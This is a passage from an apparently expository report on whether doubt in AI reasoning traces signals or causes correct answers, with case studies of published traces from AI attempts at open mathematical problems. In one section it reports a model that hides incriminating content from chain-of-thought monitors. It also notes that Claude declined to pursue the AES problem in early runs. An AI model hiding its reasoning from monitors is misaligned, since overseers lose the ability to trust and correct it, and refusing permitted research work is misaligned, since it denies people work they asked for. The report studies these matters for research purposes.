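None of the studies above tested its signal on open problems. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues came closest when they compared competition problems from Omni-MATH with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

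| Measure | Omni-MATH | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, R1 / Claude | 72.5% / 69.1% | 8.6% / 9.2% |
| Share of sentences with a hedge (median) | About 10% | About 20% |
| Correlation of hedging with accuracy, R1 / Claude | −0.24 / −0.14 | −0.10 / −0.04 |
| Accuracy lost per 1,000 more words, R1 / Claude | 6.2 / 3 points | No clear pattern |

The models hedged twice as often on the harder questions, but their hedging was less correlated with wrong answers. Part of this drop occurs because a correlation shrinks when nearly all the answers are wrong, even if hedging differs just as much between right and wrong ones. A rough conversion to AUROC, which avoids this problem, gives 0.65 on the easier set and 0.60 on the harder set for R1, and 0.59 and 0.54 for Claude. Hedging was therefore a weak signal on the easier questions and a somewhat weaker one on the harder questions. Devic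 and colleagues likewise found that length and stated confidence were both less informative on the problems their models rarely solved.

A signal that an answer is right is also less reliable when the success rate is low. In the SELFDOUBT tests, about 30% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones came from traces without hedges. Since 80% of all answers were right, 96% of the answers from unhedged traces were right. If the same 30% and 5% rates held on a list of open problems where one attempt in a hundred succeeds, only about 6% of the answers from unhedged traces would be right.

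## Testing whether expressed doubt changes the result

Reasoning traces that end in wrong answers tend to contain more doubt than those that end in right ones, but this doesn't show whether the doubt affects the result. A "wait" could help the model fix a failing attempt, be a side effect of the failure, or just be a habit. Researchers can test this by changing the trace and checking whether the answer changes. Their experiments suggest that much of the doubt in a trace comes after the answer is settled. Prompting a model to reconsider can raise or lower its accuracy, depending largely on how often it was right to begin with.

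### The point where the answer is fixed

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence at which a model settles on its answer. They cut each trace after every sentence in turn, added the marker that ends the reasoning and the words "Therefore, the final answer is", and recorded the model's answer and its confidence, based on the probability of the answer's first token. They counted the model as having a guess if its confidence was above

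τ = p₀ + ½(pₙ − p₀)

where p₀ is the confidence with no trace and pₙ is the confidence after the full trace. The commitment boundary is the sentence that brings the largest single rise in confidence.

Suppose a model's confidence is 0.20 with no trace, and 0.22, 0.30, 0.91, 0.95, 0.94 and 0.98 after each successive sentence of a six-sentence trace. The threshold τ is 0.59, and the boundary is the third sentence, where confidence rises by 0.61. Half of the trace comes after that sentence.

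Real traces often have this shape. When GPT-OSS-20B worked on MATH-500, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The model reached the boundary after 43–68% of its tokens, depending on the problem set. Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model Google released in 2026, reached it after 13–23%.

Scalena and colleagues then counted the sentences that began with words such as "wait", "but" or "check" on each side of the boundary. Across three models and three problem sets, such sentences were about as common after the boundary as before it, so a reader can't tell from a "wait" whether the model's answer is still open.

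Some of the doubt before the boundary accompanies real revision. In many traces, GPT-OSS-20B made at least one confident guess that it later dropped, and these traces were more than twice as long as the others (688 tokens versus 306). Separate attempts at the same problem also tended to produce the same wrong guesses.

To test both sides of the boundary, Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's AIME 2025 traces by up to 5, then asked for the answer again.

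| Share of numbers altered | Answer unchanged, numbers before the boundary altered | Answer unchanged, numbers after it altered |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison made damage to the later text easier to recover from. When the researchers altered numbers before the boundary, they also removed everything after it, so the model had no chance to detect the damage. When they altered the later numbers, they left the earlier reasoning intact. Heavy damage to the later text still changed 28% of the answers, so errors there can spoil an answer even though the model may not need that text to reach it.

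The definition of the boundary also makes later doubt look less useful than it is, because researchers can only locate the boundary once they have the whole trace. If a late check had overturned the answer, the largest rise in confidence would probably have come after that check, which would then count as useful reasoning. A check that confirms the answer counts as idle, even though nobody could have known beforehand that it would find no error.

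A fairer test is to stop the model partway through its trace, without knowing what it would write next. Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to detect from activations when GPT-OSS-20B had settled on its final answer, and stopped the model there. On MATH-500, a cautious stopping rule saved 26% of the tokens and kept 98% of the accuracy, while a less cautious one saved 39% and kept 89%. On a set of logic puzzles, stopping early saved only 6% of the tokens, and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%. The paper's abstract calls the accuracy loss negligible, which is hard to reconcile with the puzzle result.

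Scalena and colleagues dropped traces for problems the model answered correctly without reasoning, so all of these traces came from problems where reasoning clearly helped. They also note that asking for an answer partway through pushes the model to commit when it might have kept deliberating.

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ye, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in three older models that do not produce long reasoning. Steps after the first 70–85% of a solution had little effect on the answer, or a negative one. But the models' arithmetic solutions were only about six steps long, so this last portion could be a single closing step.

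### Doubt that a trace leaves out

A trace can also omit doubt that does affect the answer. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that even the strongest models can't solve a complex problem in one step of computation, so they write down intermediate results and read them back. A model's depth is the amount of computation it can do in one step, so a deeper model can do more before it has to write anything.

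A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, adds depth by passing each token's activations through some of its layers more than once before producing the next token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, cites Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model that runs its 22 layers twice, for an effective depth of 44. This takes less memory than 44 separate layers, but the computation is no deeper. Either kind of model might therefore compare two methods and reject one without writing "alternatively".

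In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra. Raschka considers this very likely but notes that OpenAI had not officially confirmed it. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Raschka also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If that is right, Astra can't do much more per token than an older model of twice the depth, and it still has to work through long arguments in its written trace.

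Astra's traces seem to be less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include incriminating information. According to Gizmodo, the OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak attributes the decline to greater intelligence, not to changes in architecture. These findings concern misbehaviour, and nobody has shown that they extend to doubt about a proof. They are still a reason to retest any rule based on doubt words with each new model, because a model that hedges less could be leaving out doubts it still has.

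### Recovery from a damaged trace

Cutting off the end of a trace tests only late doubt. To study doubt in the middle, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, damaged traces at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and let the models continue. The damage included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia, random characters and the start of an unrelated chain of thought. They also tried two harmless changes, a correct step from another model and a paraphrase of the trace so far. They tested nine open-weight reasoning models on 600 mathematics problems that all nine had solved, and on further sets of science and logic problems. They sampled eight continuations each time, and a model passed if at least five reached the right answer.

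Most models passed nearly every time. The two strongest still passed in more than 99% of cases after five wrong steps in a row. Recovery depended much more on the model than on the text it was continuing. When QwQ-32B finished traces that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had started, it passed 97% of the time. When the small model finished QwQ-32B's traces, it passed 67% of the time, hardly better than its 65% when working alone.

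To see how the models recovered, von Recum and colleagues had a language model judge whether each of the 20 sentences after the damage expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. In undamaged traces, 15.3% of sentences did. The share jumped right after the damage and returned to normal within about five sentences. In one example, a model read the Wikipedia paragraph, noted that it was about slavery and the Civil War, and went back to its problem about a two-digit number. Doubt like this responds to something that really is wrong. But traces that recovered contained only slightly more of it than traces that didn't, so it can't explain much of why some recovered and others didn't.

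The main evidence that doubt helps cause recovery comes from paraphrasing the reasoning traces. Paraphrasing removed most expressions of doubt, leaving them in only 6.8% of sentences, and the models then expressed doubt in only 7.6% of the sentences they added. Although paraphrasing introduced no errors, it lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that the models lost a signal that prompts them to correct themselves.

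This is plausible, but a paraphrase changes much more than the expressed doubt. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has no reasoning training, did the rewriting, and its text reads like the start of a short, finished solution. A model that continues in that style might stop early for reasons unrelated to hedging. Deleting only the expressions of doubt would be a cleaner test.

The changes also affected length. The table shows the average change compared with the original trace, not counting the inserted text.

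| Model | Correct step from another model | Wrong step | Wikipedia paragraph | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +14% | +32% | +665% | −37% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | +1% | +10% | +54% | −62% |
| QwQ-32B | +8% | +16% | +167% | −44% |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | +9% | +18% | +158% | +238% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | +404% | +390% | +625% | +331% |

Most models needed little extra text to correct a wrong step but wrote much more after irrelevant text. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus wrote about five times as much after almost any interruption, even a correct step, so error correction can't explain its extra length. Von Recum and colleagues describe paraphrasing as shortening traces, but it did so for only seven of the nine models. The other two wrote more than three times as much.

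### Taking "wait" out and putting it in

A more direct way to test whether a doubt word such as "wait" changes the result is to suppress it. The software subtracts a penalty from the word's score before applying softmax. A penalty of 5 divides the word's odds by e⁵, or about 148, so a probability of 0.5 falls to about 0.007.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (June 2025) reported that penalizing eight expressions, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "alternatively", shortened responses by around 1,000 tokens. Accuracy on MATH500 stayed about the same at every difficulty level. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!* (June 2025) suppressed words such as "Wait" and "Hmm" in models similar to DeepSeek-R1, and also reported shorter traces without a loss of performance on problems involving text, images and video.

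These results show that models of that period could do without words like "wait". The models may still have relied on checking, because a model that can't write "wait" can still recompute a sum or try a second method. MATH500 is also fairly easy for reasoning models, so there were few failed attempts that rechecking could have corrected.

In January 2025, the s1 project forced a model to keep reasoning by blocking the marker that ends the reasoning and adding "Wait". Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 50% to 57%, but the contest has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to two more correct answers.

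Von Recum and colleagues ran a larger and more recent test, repeating their experiment on 326 logic problems with "Wait" added immediately after each change to the trace. The table shows the average effect on the pass rate across their models, in percentage points.

| Change to the trace | "Wait" added early (10%) | "Wait" added late (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Start of an unrelated chain of thought | +20.5 | +6.7 |
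| Wikipedia paragraph | +3.2 | +1.4 |
| Paraphrase | +3.0 | +0.2 |
| Wrong step | +0.9 | +0.6 |
| Correct step from another model | +0.6 | +0.1 |

The word "Wait" helped most when the model had started reasoning about something else and might not have returned to the problem on its own. It did little after a wrong step, probably because the models usually caught those without it. The benefit also varied by model. EXAONE-Deep-32B gained 10.9 points on average from an early "Wait", while QwQ-32B, which already recovered almost every time, gained 0.3.

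Adding a single word of hesitation after a paraphrase helped only a little, which is some evidence that lost doubt is not the whole reason paraphrasing does damage. If it were the main reason, restoring some doubt should have helped more, although one word may not be enough to change the style of everything that follows.

### Spontaneous changes of direction

Doubt matters most when it leads a model to abandon its approach. DeepSeek highlighted moments in R1's training when the model wrote something like "Wait, let's re-evaluate" and then found the answer. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured how often such changes lead to the right answer. They trained small Qwen and Llama models with GRPO on mathematics, and one of them also on cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-car puzzle. They saved the models at regular intervals and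 collected over a million traces. They counted a trace as changing approach only if it contained a phrase of reconsideration and GPT-4o judged that the model had revised its plan.

About 6.3% of the traces changed direction. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, these traces reached the right answer 2.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% for the rest. More than 80% of the changes occurred in Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved, so this comparison is misleading and the results for mathematics alone are more informative.

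| Model, mathematics only | Traces that changed direction | Accuracy with a change | Accuracy without | Difference after adjusting for the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% | −8.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5% | 28.2% | 66.1% | −8.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.0% | 28.2% | 45.7% | −5.3 points |

The last column comes from regressions that compare attempts at the same problem, so a large part of the raw gap reflects which problems lead models to change direction. The remaining difference is negative. However, a model is more likely to abandon a plan that is already going badly, so, as with long traces, the difference doesn't mean that changing direction does harm.

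Changing direction wasn't reliably useful even when the model was uncertain. Among the fifth of Qwen2.5-1.5B's mathematics traces with the highest average token entropy, those that changed direction were 7.4 points less accurate than those that didn't. The gap was 22.9 points in the other four-fifths. After adjustment, the gap in the high-entropy group was too small to distinguish from zero.

The rate of 6.3% probably doesn't apply to models that write long traces. GPT-4o received only the first 4,096 characters of each trace, or roughly 1,000 tokens, so it would have missed any change after that point. The paper also includes tests of DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500, but the rates it reports are inconsistent, with at most 0.25% in the text and about 5% in the detailed results. R1's accuracy there was around 54%, far below the 97% that DeepSeek reported for the same problems, so something in the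 setup may have lowered it.

### Prompting a model to reconsider

D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also triggered reconsideration themselves. After a model had answered, they ran it again with an added instruction: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." The cue did not interrupt the first trace.

In mathematics, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second pass corrected 50,574 wrong answers and spoiled 23,500 right ones. The same intervention lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by 4.2 points. The counts of corrected and spoiled answers help to explain the contrast. If a is the accuracy of the first pass, r is the share of wrong answers that the second pass repairs and d is the share of right answers that it loses, then

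change in accuracy = (1 − a)r − ad

This is positive only if a is below r/(r + d), the break-even accuracy. The rates below follow from the published counts.

| Model and task | First-pass accuracy (a) | Wrong answers repaired (r) | Right answers lost (d) | Break-even accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 32% | 23% | 23% | 51% | +8.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 55% | 34% | 17% | 67% | +6.0 points |
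| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 44% | 22% | 37% | 37% | −4.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 10% | 7% | 62% | 10% | +0.5 points |

Llama corrected wrong answers about as often as the smallest Qwen model did, but it changed right answers to wrong ones much more often. On crosswords, the two kinds of change nearly cancelled out, as one would expect if the second pass were just a fresh attempt.

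The gain in mathematics was larger when the model had been uncertain. Accuracy rose by 15.4 points on the 20% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers with the highest entropy, compared with 5.8 points on the rest. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro conclude that uncertainty can be turned into productive reflection.

A simpler explanation is that high-entropy answers were more often wrong, so reconsideration had more wrong answers to fix and fewer right ones to spoil. First-pass accuracy was 19.7% for high-entropy answers and 35.9% for the others. With the same repair and loss rates for both groups, the formula predicts gains of 14.2 points for high-entropy answers and 6.7 for the others. These predictions are close to the observed gains, even though they assume that entropy has no effect on how well reconsideration works.

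The paper's regressions give conflicting results on whether higher entropy makes a right answer after the cue more likely. One, on a small set of runs from the end of training, found that an increase of one standard deviation in entropy more than doubled the odds of a right answer. Another, on 464,000 pairs of answers, found almost no relation after accounting for whether the first answer was right. For Llama, higher entropy was associated with slightly lower odds. The larger analyses, which deserve more weight, suggest that entropy helps identify answers that are probably wrong, but not those that a second look is especially likely to fix.

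### When doubt is worth its cost

On problems with known answers, doubt is most useful when a model has made a mistake it wouldn't otherwise notice. Asking for a second look also helps when the first answer is usually wrong and the model rarely abandons right ones. Researchers can measure both rates on a few hundred solved problems before relying on the method. Abandoning even a small share of right answers matters when a model is already accurate. If a model that gets 90% right corrects 30% of its wrong answers and abandons 5% of its right ones, its accuracy falls by 1.5 points.

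Doubt expressed after a model has settled on an answer mostly wastes tokens, and a tested stopping rule can save some of them. It is safer to set such a rule separately for each model and type of problem, because it lowered accuracy substantially on the logic puzzles.

Having a model recheck its answer uses roughly as many tokens as another independent attempt. The natural baseline for any method that prompts a model to doubt itself is therefore a plain majority vote over independent attempts with the same token budget.

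## Reading published traces of attempts at open problems

Almost all the experiments so far used problems with known answers. For open problems, the public evidence consists mainly of a few documents that AI companies released alongside a successful result. Such a document may not be the text the model wrote while it worked, so anyone reading it for signs of doubt should first check what kind of document it is.

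### Raw, rewritten and reconstructed traces

In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled the unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) linked to an "abridged version" of the model's chain of thought. The abstract of that document, *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*, describes it as a "rewritten summary", so the sentences may not be the model's own, whereas an abridged text normally keeps the original wording of the passages it includes. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reported that no outside expert had seen the original output, and Smithsonian magazine reported that OpenAI had not released it.

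OpenAI also published the proof as a research paper, *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*. Alon and colleagues explain in their companion remarks that the model generated the mathematics in one attempt and that people then improved the presentation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A paper like this contains the argument that worked and little about the search for it.

A reconstruction is a later account of how a proof came about. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, came with what the company called a narration of the model's thinking for each result. Willison (2026), writing under the same title, describes the narration as a document that a language model generated from OpenAI's unpublished reasoning traces.

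| Question | Complete raw trace | Rewritten trace | Later reconstruction | Finished proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often did the model write "wait" or "maybe"? | Yes | No | No | No |
| How many tokens did it need? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Which routes did it try and drop? | Yes, if it wrote them down | Those the rewriter kept | Those the writer chose to include | No |
| In what order did the ideas come? | Yes | Probably | Uncertain | No |
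| Why does the proof use this method? | Often | Sometimes | A plausible account, perhaps with hindsight | Rarely |
| Is the result correct? | No | No | No | Yes, once someone has checked it |

Rewriting a trace makes its count of doubt words unreliable. The experiment by von Recum and colleagues showed that a paraphrase can remove most of these words and leave the mathematics unchanged. Many paragraphs in OpenAI's rewritten trace begin with "maybe" or "could", but nobody outside the company can tell how many of those words the model wrote or how many others the rewriting removed. If the summary is faithful, readers can still learn from it which ideas the model considered and why it dropped them.

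### The unit distance problem

The problem is to find the largest number of pairs of points that can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a flat surface. In Scientific American's example, nine dots spaced one inch apart make 8 such pairs in a row and 12 in a three-by-three grid. In a large grid, nearly every point has four neighbours one inch away, which gives about 2n pairs, since each pair uses two points.

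A finer grid does better. Take grid points that are a knight's move apart, as in chess. The distance between them is √5 grid steps. If you shrink the grid until that distance is one inch, each point away from the edges has eight neighbours, for about 4n pairs. At a distance of √65 steps there are 16 neighbours and about 8n pairs. The number doubles because 65 = 5 × 13, and each new prime of the right kind (5, 13, 17, 29 and so on) in the squared distance doubles the number of neighbours. But longer distances need larger grids, so the gain is slow. In 1946 Erdős showed that a careful choice of distance gives about

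n^(1 + c/log log n)

pairs, where c is a constant. Since log log n grows without limit, the exponent approaches 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, so that for any fixed δ above 0 the number of pairs eventually stays below n^(1+δ).

OpenAI's model disproved this by constructing arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for some fixed δ and infinitely many n. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014.

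The construction starts by treating each point of a grid as a number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced this system with larger ones, called number fields. The degree of a number field is how many ordinary fractions it takes to specify one of its numbers, which is two for numbers like a + bi. In suitable fields, a prime splits into more factors as the degree rises, and each additional pair of factors doubles the number of possible directions. The number theorist Arul Shankar explains in the companion remarks that Erdős fixed the field and varied the primes, and that the model did the reverse.

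The difficulty is that most combinations of factors do not correspond to an actual number in the field. If t primes split completely, there are 2^(td) combinations, where d is half the degree of the field. They fall into at most H^d classes, where H depends on how complicated the fields are, and only combinations in the same class can be turned into directions. The largest class therefore has at least

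2^(td) / H^d = (2^t / H)^d

members. If H were 1,000, ten primes would give 1.024^d, which grows without limit as d increases. Nine primes would give 0.512^d, which is useless.

### What the rewritten trace contains

The rewritten trace runs to more than fifty pages. In the opening pages the model considers both a proof and a disproof, and it drops most ideas within a paragraph or two. One early idea is to pick many directions at random and combine them into a structure like a high-dimensional cube. This gives about ½n log₂ n pairs, fewer than Erdős's grid for large n, and the model calls it "cute, but much weaker". The model returns at least twice both to this construction and to an attempt to borrow dense examples from finite number systems, and it rejects each every time for much the same reason.

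Much of the doubt has a clear mathematical function. The number of pairs can't exceed a constant times n^(4/3), by a theorem from 1984. When a rough estimate on page 8 implies that there could be nearly n² pairs, the model writes that this can't be right and looks for something it has overlooked. This kind of doubt corrects an error, and a reader can check whether it was justified.

General pessimism is a worse guide. Also on page 8, the model finds that fields of higher degree give only the same kind of bound as Erdős's grid, and writes "Degree has not helped yet". On page 9, it considers a sequence of fields of growing degree and bounded complexity in which a fixed prime splits completely. The final construction relies on such a sequence, but here the model finds too many unresolved problems and moves on to other ideas. By page 33, it concludes that every route so far either does no better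 than Erdős or requires mathematical objects that nobody has shown to exist. Two pages later, it describes number fields as offering at best a conditional disproof, but on page 52 it lists the ingredients of a complete disproof. If the rewriting preserved the order of events, someone who trusted the model's conclusion on page 33 would have stopped the attempt too early.

After page 52, the model's doubts concern particular quantities. It questions whether the number of classes stays below H^d. If the bound were d^d, the formula above would become (2^t/d)^d, which shrinks once d exceeds 2^t, so no fixed number of primes would be enough. It also questions how to choose the fields and primes. If it first picks the primes and then looks for fields in which they split, the fields become so complicated that H grows faster than 2^t. The model then considers that the obstacle "may have come from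 choosing the primes in the wrong order". If it picks the starting field first, H stays fixed while it adds primes. The primes may be very large, but this only makes δ smaller, and any positive δ disproves the conjecture. In the short version of the proof by Alon and colleagues, the explicit value of δ is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸.

### How mathematicians read it

Shankar noted that the model spent a significant majority of its thoughts looking for a counterexample, although most experts believed the conjecture. He says it moved quickly through ideas from a wide range of mathematics, then became methodical when it reached the crucial idea, in a paragraph that begins "Suppose optimistically that...". He takes the preference for counterexamples as a sign of some combination of good intuition, willingness to try long shots, and a predisposition to attempt constructions.

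The proportion is hard to interpret, since Shankar apparently saw only the edited version. A summary of a successful disproof could easily keep more of the search for a counterexample than of the failed attempts at a proof. The prompt may also matter. According to Scientific American, OpenAI asked the model whether Erdős was right, which leaves both answers open. The opening of the trace suggests that the question was about a slightly stronger claim, that the number of pairs is at most n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C. This would be easier to disprove than the usual conjecture. Without the exact prompt and repeated runs, one can't tell how much of the preference came from the model. OpenAI did rerun its models on the problem with different amounts of computing, but it reported how often they succeeded, not which side they tried.

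The switch from quick trials to methodical work is easier to accept, because it concerns the content of the trace and the pages from 52 on fit the description. But people might recognize this pattern only in hindsight. A model may work just as methodically on an idea that later fails, and a successful trace can't show how often this happens.

Several mathematicians explain why people had not followed the same route. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using varying number fields of bounded degree. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but he calls this "a very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often fails. It requires deciding how large the primes should be, how many should split and how large a region to use, and it is hard to keep an intuition for how these choices interact. The model had to make the same choices, and much of the later part of its trace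 deals with them.

Sawin gives a more specific reason. The natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to fix one number field and use more and more primes. This gives exactly Erdős's bound whichever field you choose, so a mathematician who tried a few fields would see no sign that the choice mattered. The model's results on page 8 were no more encouraging, but it went on to consider splitting. When Gowers asked what hint would have helped an expert most at this stage, Sawin suggested trying fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded.

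Thomas Bloom adds that, to succeed, a person would have needed to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove the conjecture despite Erdős's opinion, believe that other number fields were worth exploring, and know enough about infinite sequences of fields. Each condition is uncommon, and few people would meet all four. Bloom attributes the model's success to patience combined with wide technical knowledge. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that the experts who wrote the remarks could have found a counterexample in about the time they spent studying the model's, but that they had no particular reason to look for one.

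Gowers considers whether AI searches through ideas less efficiently than people do. He sees no obvious sign of this in the trace, but cautions that each written step could have involved a lot of additional "actual thought". A model can do some of its reasoning without writing it down (see the previous section), and for the unit distance trace, the rewriting may also have removed steps. The number of ideas on the page is therefore a poor measure of how much work the model did or how hard it found the problem.

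A trace can still explain choices that the finished proof does not. The model's proof used sequences of fields built from steps of degree 3, although Alon and colleagues found steps of degree 2 slightly simpler to write down. They were unsure why the model had used degree 3, but a line in the trace mentions possible "nuisances" with degree 2 that disappear with degree 3. This concern seems to have made the argument more complicated than it needed to be, but not wrong.

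### One session from a longer search

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a faster attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption standard. Anthropic also released Claude's chain of thought from the session in which it found the key idea.

According to Anthropic, Claude begins the session by reviewing earlier agents' findings and reading critiques of their work. It then proposes and rejects several new ideas before arriving at the one that works, which it named the Möbius Bridge. It tests the idea mathematically and by computer, and writes a report that later agents used to develop the rest of the attack.

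The sequence resembles the unit distance trace, with many short attempts followed by sustained work on one idea. However, the AES session started from other agents' results, and some of the failures that shaped the search happened before it began. Claude wrote about a billion tokens in the whole project, after early runs in which it declined to pursue the problem, so a single session gives little idea of how much doubt or failure the project involved. Counts of doubt words in the session could also mislead if the text isn't verbatim, since Anthropic often releases summaries of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text.

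Another result in the same report shows that one agent's record can mislead. Two Claude agents considered the same idea for attacking HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The first rejected it as infeasible, while the second found a way to make it work. They exchanged messages and eventually agreed that the attack was effective. Someone who read the first agent's trace only up to the rejection would presumably have thought the agent was reasonably dropping a bad idea.

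OpenAI's reconstructions of its ten proofs are weaker evidence about doubt than either of these traces. A model that already knows the final argument can easily make the search look more direct than it was, as people often do when they describe their own discoveries. OpenAI also released Lean versions of the proofs, so a computer has checked every step of the mathematics, but this doesn't verify the account of how the model found them, which outside readers can't check without the original traces.

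### The missing failures

All of these documents were selected before publication. OpenAI found the unit distance result while evaluating its model on a collection of Erdős problems, and published a trace for the one it had solved. The selection began with an automated grader, which marked the solution as correct before OpenAI's researchers looked at it, according to cuberoot.me, a personal website that summarizes the proof paper's statement on AI use.

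OpenAI calls the ten proofs "a selection" of results. It says the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000, which Willison takes to mean $2,000 per solution. He points out that the company didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. He would also like to see the prompts.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at open problems and 2 succeed. Both successful traces contain a stage of methodical work on one idea, and so do 49 of the 98 failures. Someone who reads only the successes sees this stage every time and may take it as a sign that a solution is near. However, only 2 of the 51 attempts with this stage succeed, or about 4%. That is better than the overall rate of 2%, but still far too low to act on.

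Contests with a fixed list of problems partly avoid this difficulty because they count failures as well as successes. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes First Proof, a February 2026 challenge that gave entrants a week to have AI models solve ten research-level questions. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems* reports that OpenAI solved five, with experts reviewing the outputs and asking the model to expand on some answers. The FrontierMath Erdős runs described earlier also count failures. These counts give a success rate, but readers also need the failed traces to learn whether they differ from the successful ones.

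The closest thing to a public record of failure comes from an attempt at the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026, when it was still unproved. The hypothesis says that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a particular line. Scientific American noted at the time that most serious mathematicians would never attempt it because they saw it as a waste of time. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how a staff member who is not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it. Claude tried 650 ideas without success. In a second session, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. Two of them developed the key ideas, 13 contributed to those ideas, and 30 tried to find new ones and failed. The others checked the arguments or helped write the paper. Claude did not prove the hypothesis,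 but it raised the proportion of zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

Anthropic lists both "detailed transcripts" of the process and a separate explanation by Claude of how it reached the result. Researchers could test how well the explanation matches the transcripts, and compare the ideas in the transcripts that failed with the few that succeeded. No such comparison appears to be public yet. The transcripts are also a selected case, because the attempt produced a result worth announcing. There appears to be no large public collection of raw traces from ordinary, unsuccessful attempts at open problems.

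### A disproof that the model would not assert

An attempt can also count as a failure because the model doesn't believe its own result. Anthropic's *An unconditional chain, not asserted* documents an example, in which an AI solver attempted the Erdős–Szemerédi sum–product conjecture without hints or access to earlier work on it.

The conjecture concerns how many different sums and products you can form from a set of numbers. The numbers from 1 to 10 give only 19 different sums of two numbers (2 to 20), but 42 different products. The first ten powers of 2 give 19 different products and 55 different sums. Under the conjecture, a large set can't have few of both. For a set of n numbers, at least one of the two counts should be close to n², or more exactly, above n^(2−δ) for any fixed δ above 0 once n is large enough.

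The solver constructed sets for which both counts appeared to stay below n^(2−δ), with δ around 0.00002. Like the unit distance construction, it used number fields of growing degree and bounded complexity. The solver then commissioned an independent check, which found two repairable errors and no contradiction with any known theorem. The check also found that a step the solver had treated as an open assumption seemed to follow from known results. If so, the solver had disproved the conjecture outright.

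The solver declined to claim a disproof. It wrote in its final output that experts strongly believe the conjecture and that the construction uses only elementary counting and classical results, so "the overwhelmingly likely explanation" was an error that both passes had missed.

Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues disproved the conjecture for the real numbers after the unit distance result, using similar techniques. The conclusion the solver rejected was therefore correct, although this doesn't confirm every step of the solver's argument. Bloom said he had thought about the problem quite a bit before and was surprised by the outcome. According to Smithsonian magazine, he explained that people try harder once they know something might be possible. The solver worked without access to earlier research on the problem, so it didn't have that information.

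The document contains two kinds of doubt that a count of hedges would not separate. The first is about an estimate for number fields on which, according to the check, the whole result depended. The solver recommended verifying this estimate against the literature, which a number theorist could do. The second is that experts believe the opposite, which makes the argument less likely to be right but doesn't show where an error might be. Anthropic's document combines verbatim passages with a reorganized version of the mathematics, so readers can use it to interpret the quoted reasons in this way, but not to measure how often the solver hesitated.

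### Signs that an idea is new

The published documents contain few clear signs of a model recognizing that it has found something new. The sum–product solver labelled its steps with tags such as "known", "sketch" and "unverified chain", which describe how well supported a step is. A step without the "known" tag may still be in a paper that the solver hasn't seen or doesn't remember.

In the unit distance trace, the model writes several times that it knows of no theorem that does what it needs. One of these remarks, on page 9, concerns a construction close to the one that eventually worked. Others concern doomed attempts to prove the conjecture. A reader therefore can't tell from such a remark whether an approach is close to working or cannot work. Late in the trace, the model calls one way of choosing the parameters the first "that really looks favorable", but this is a judgement about whether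 the method will work, not about whether anyone has used it before.

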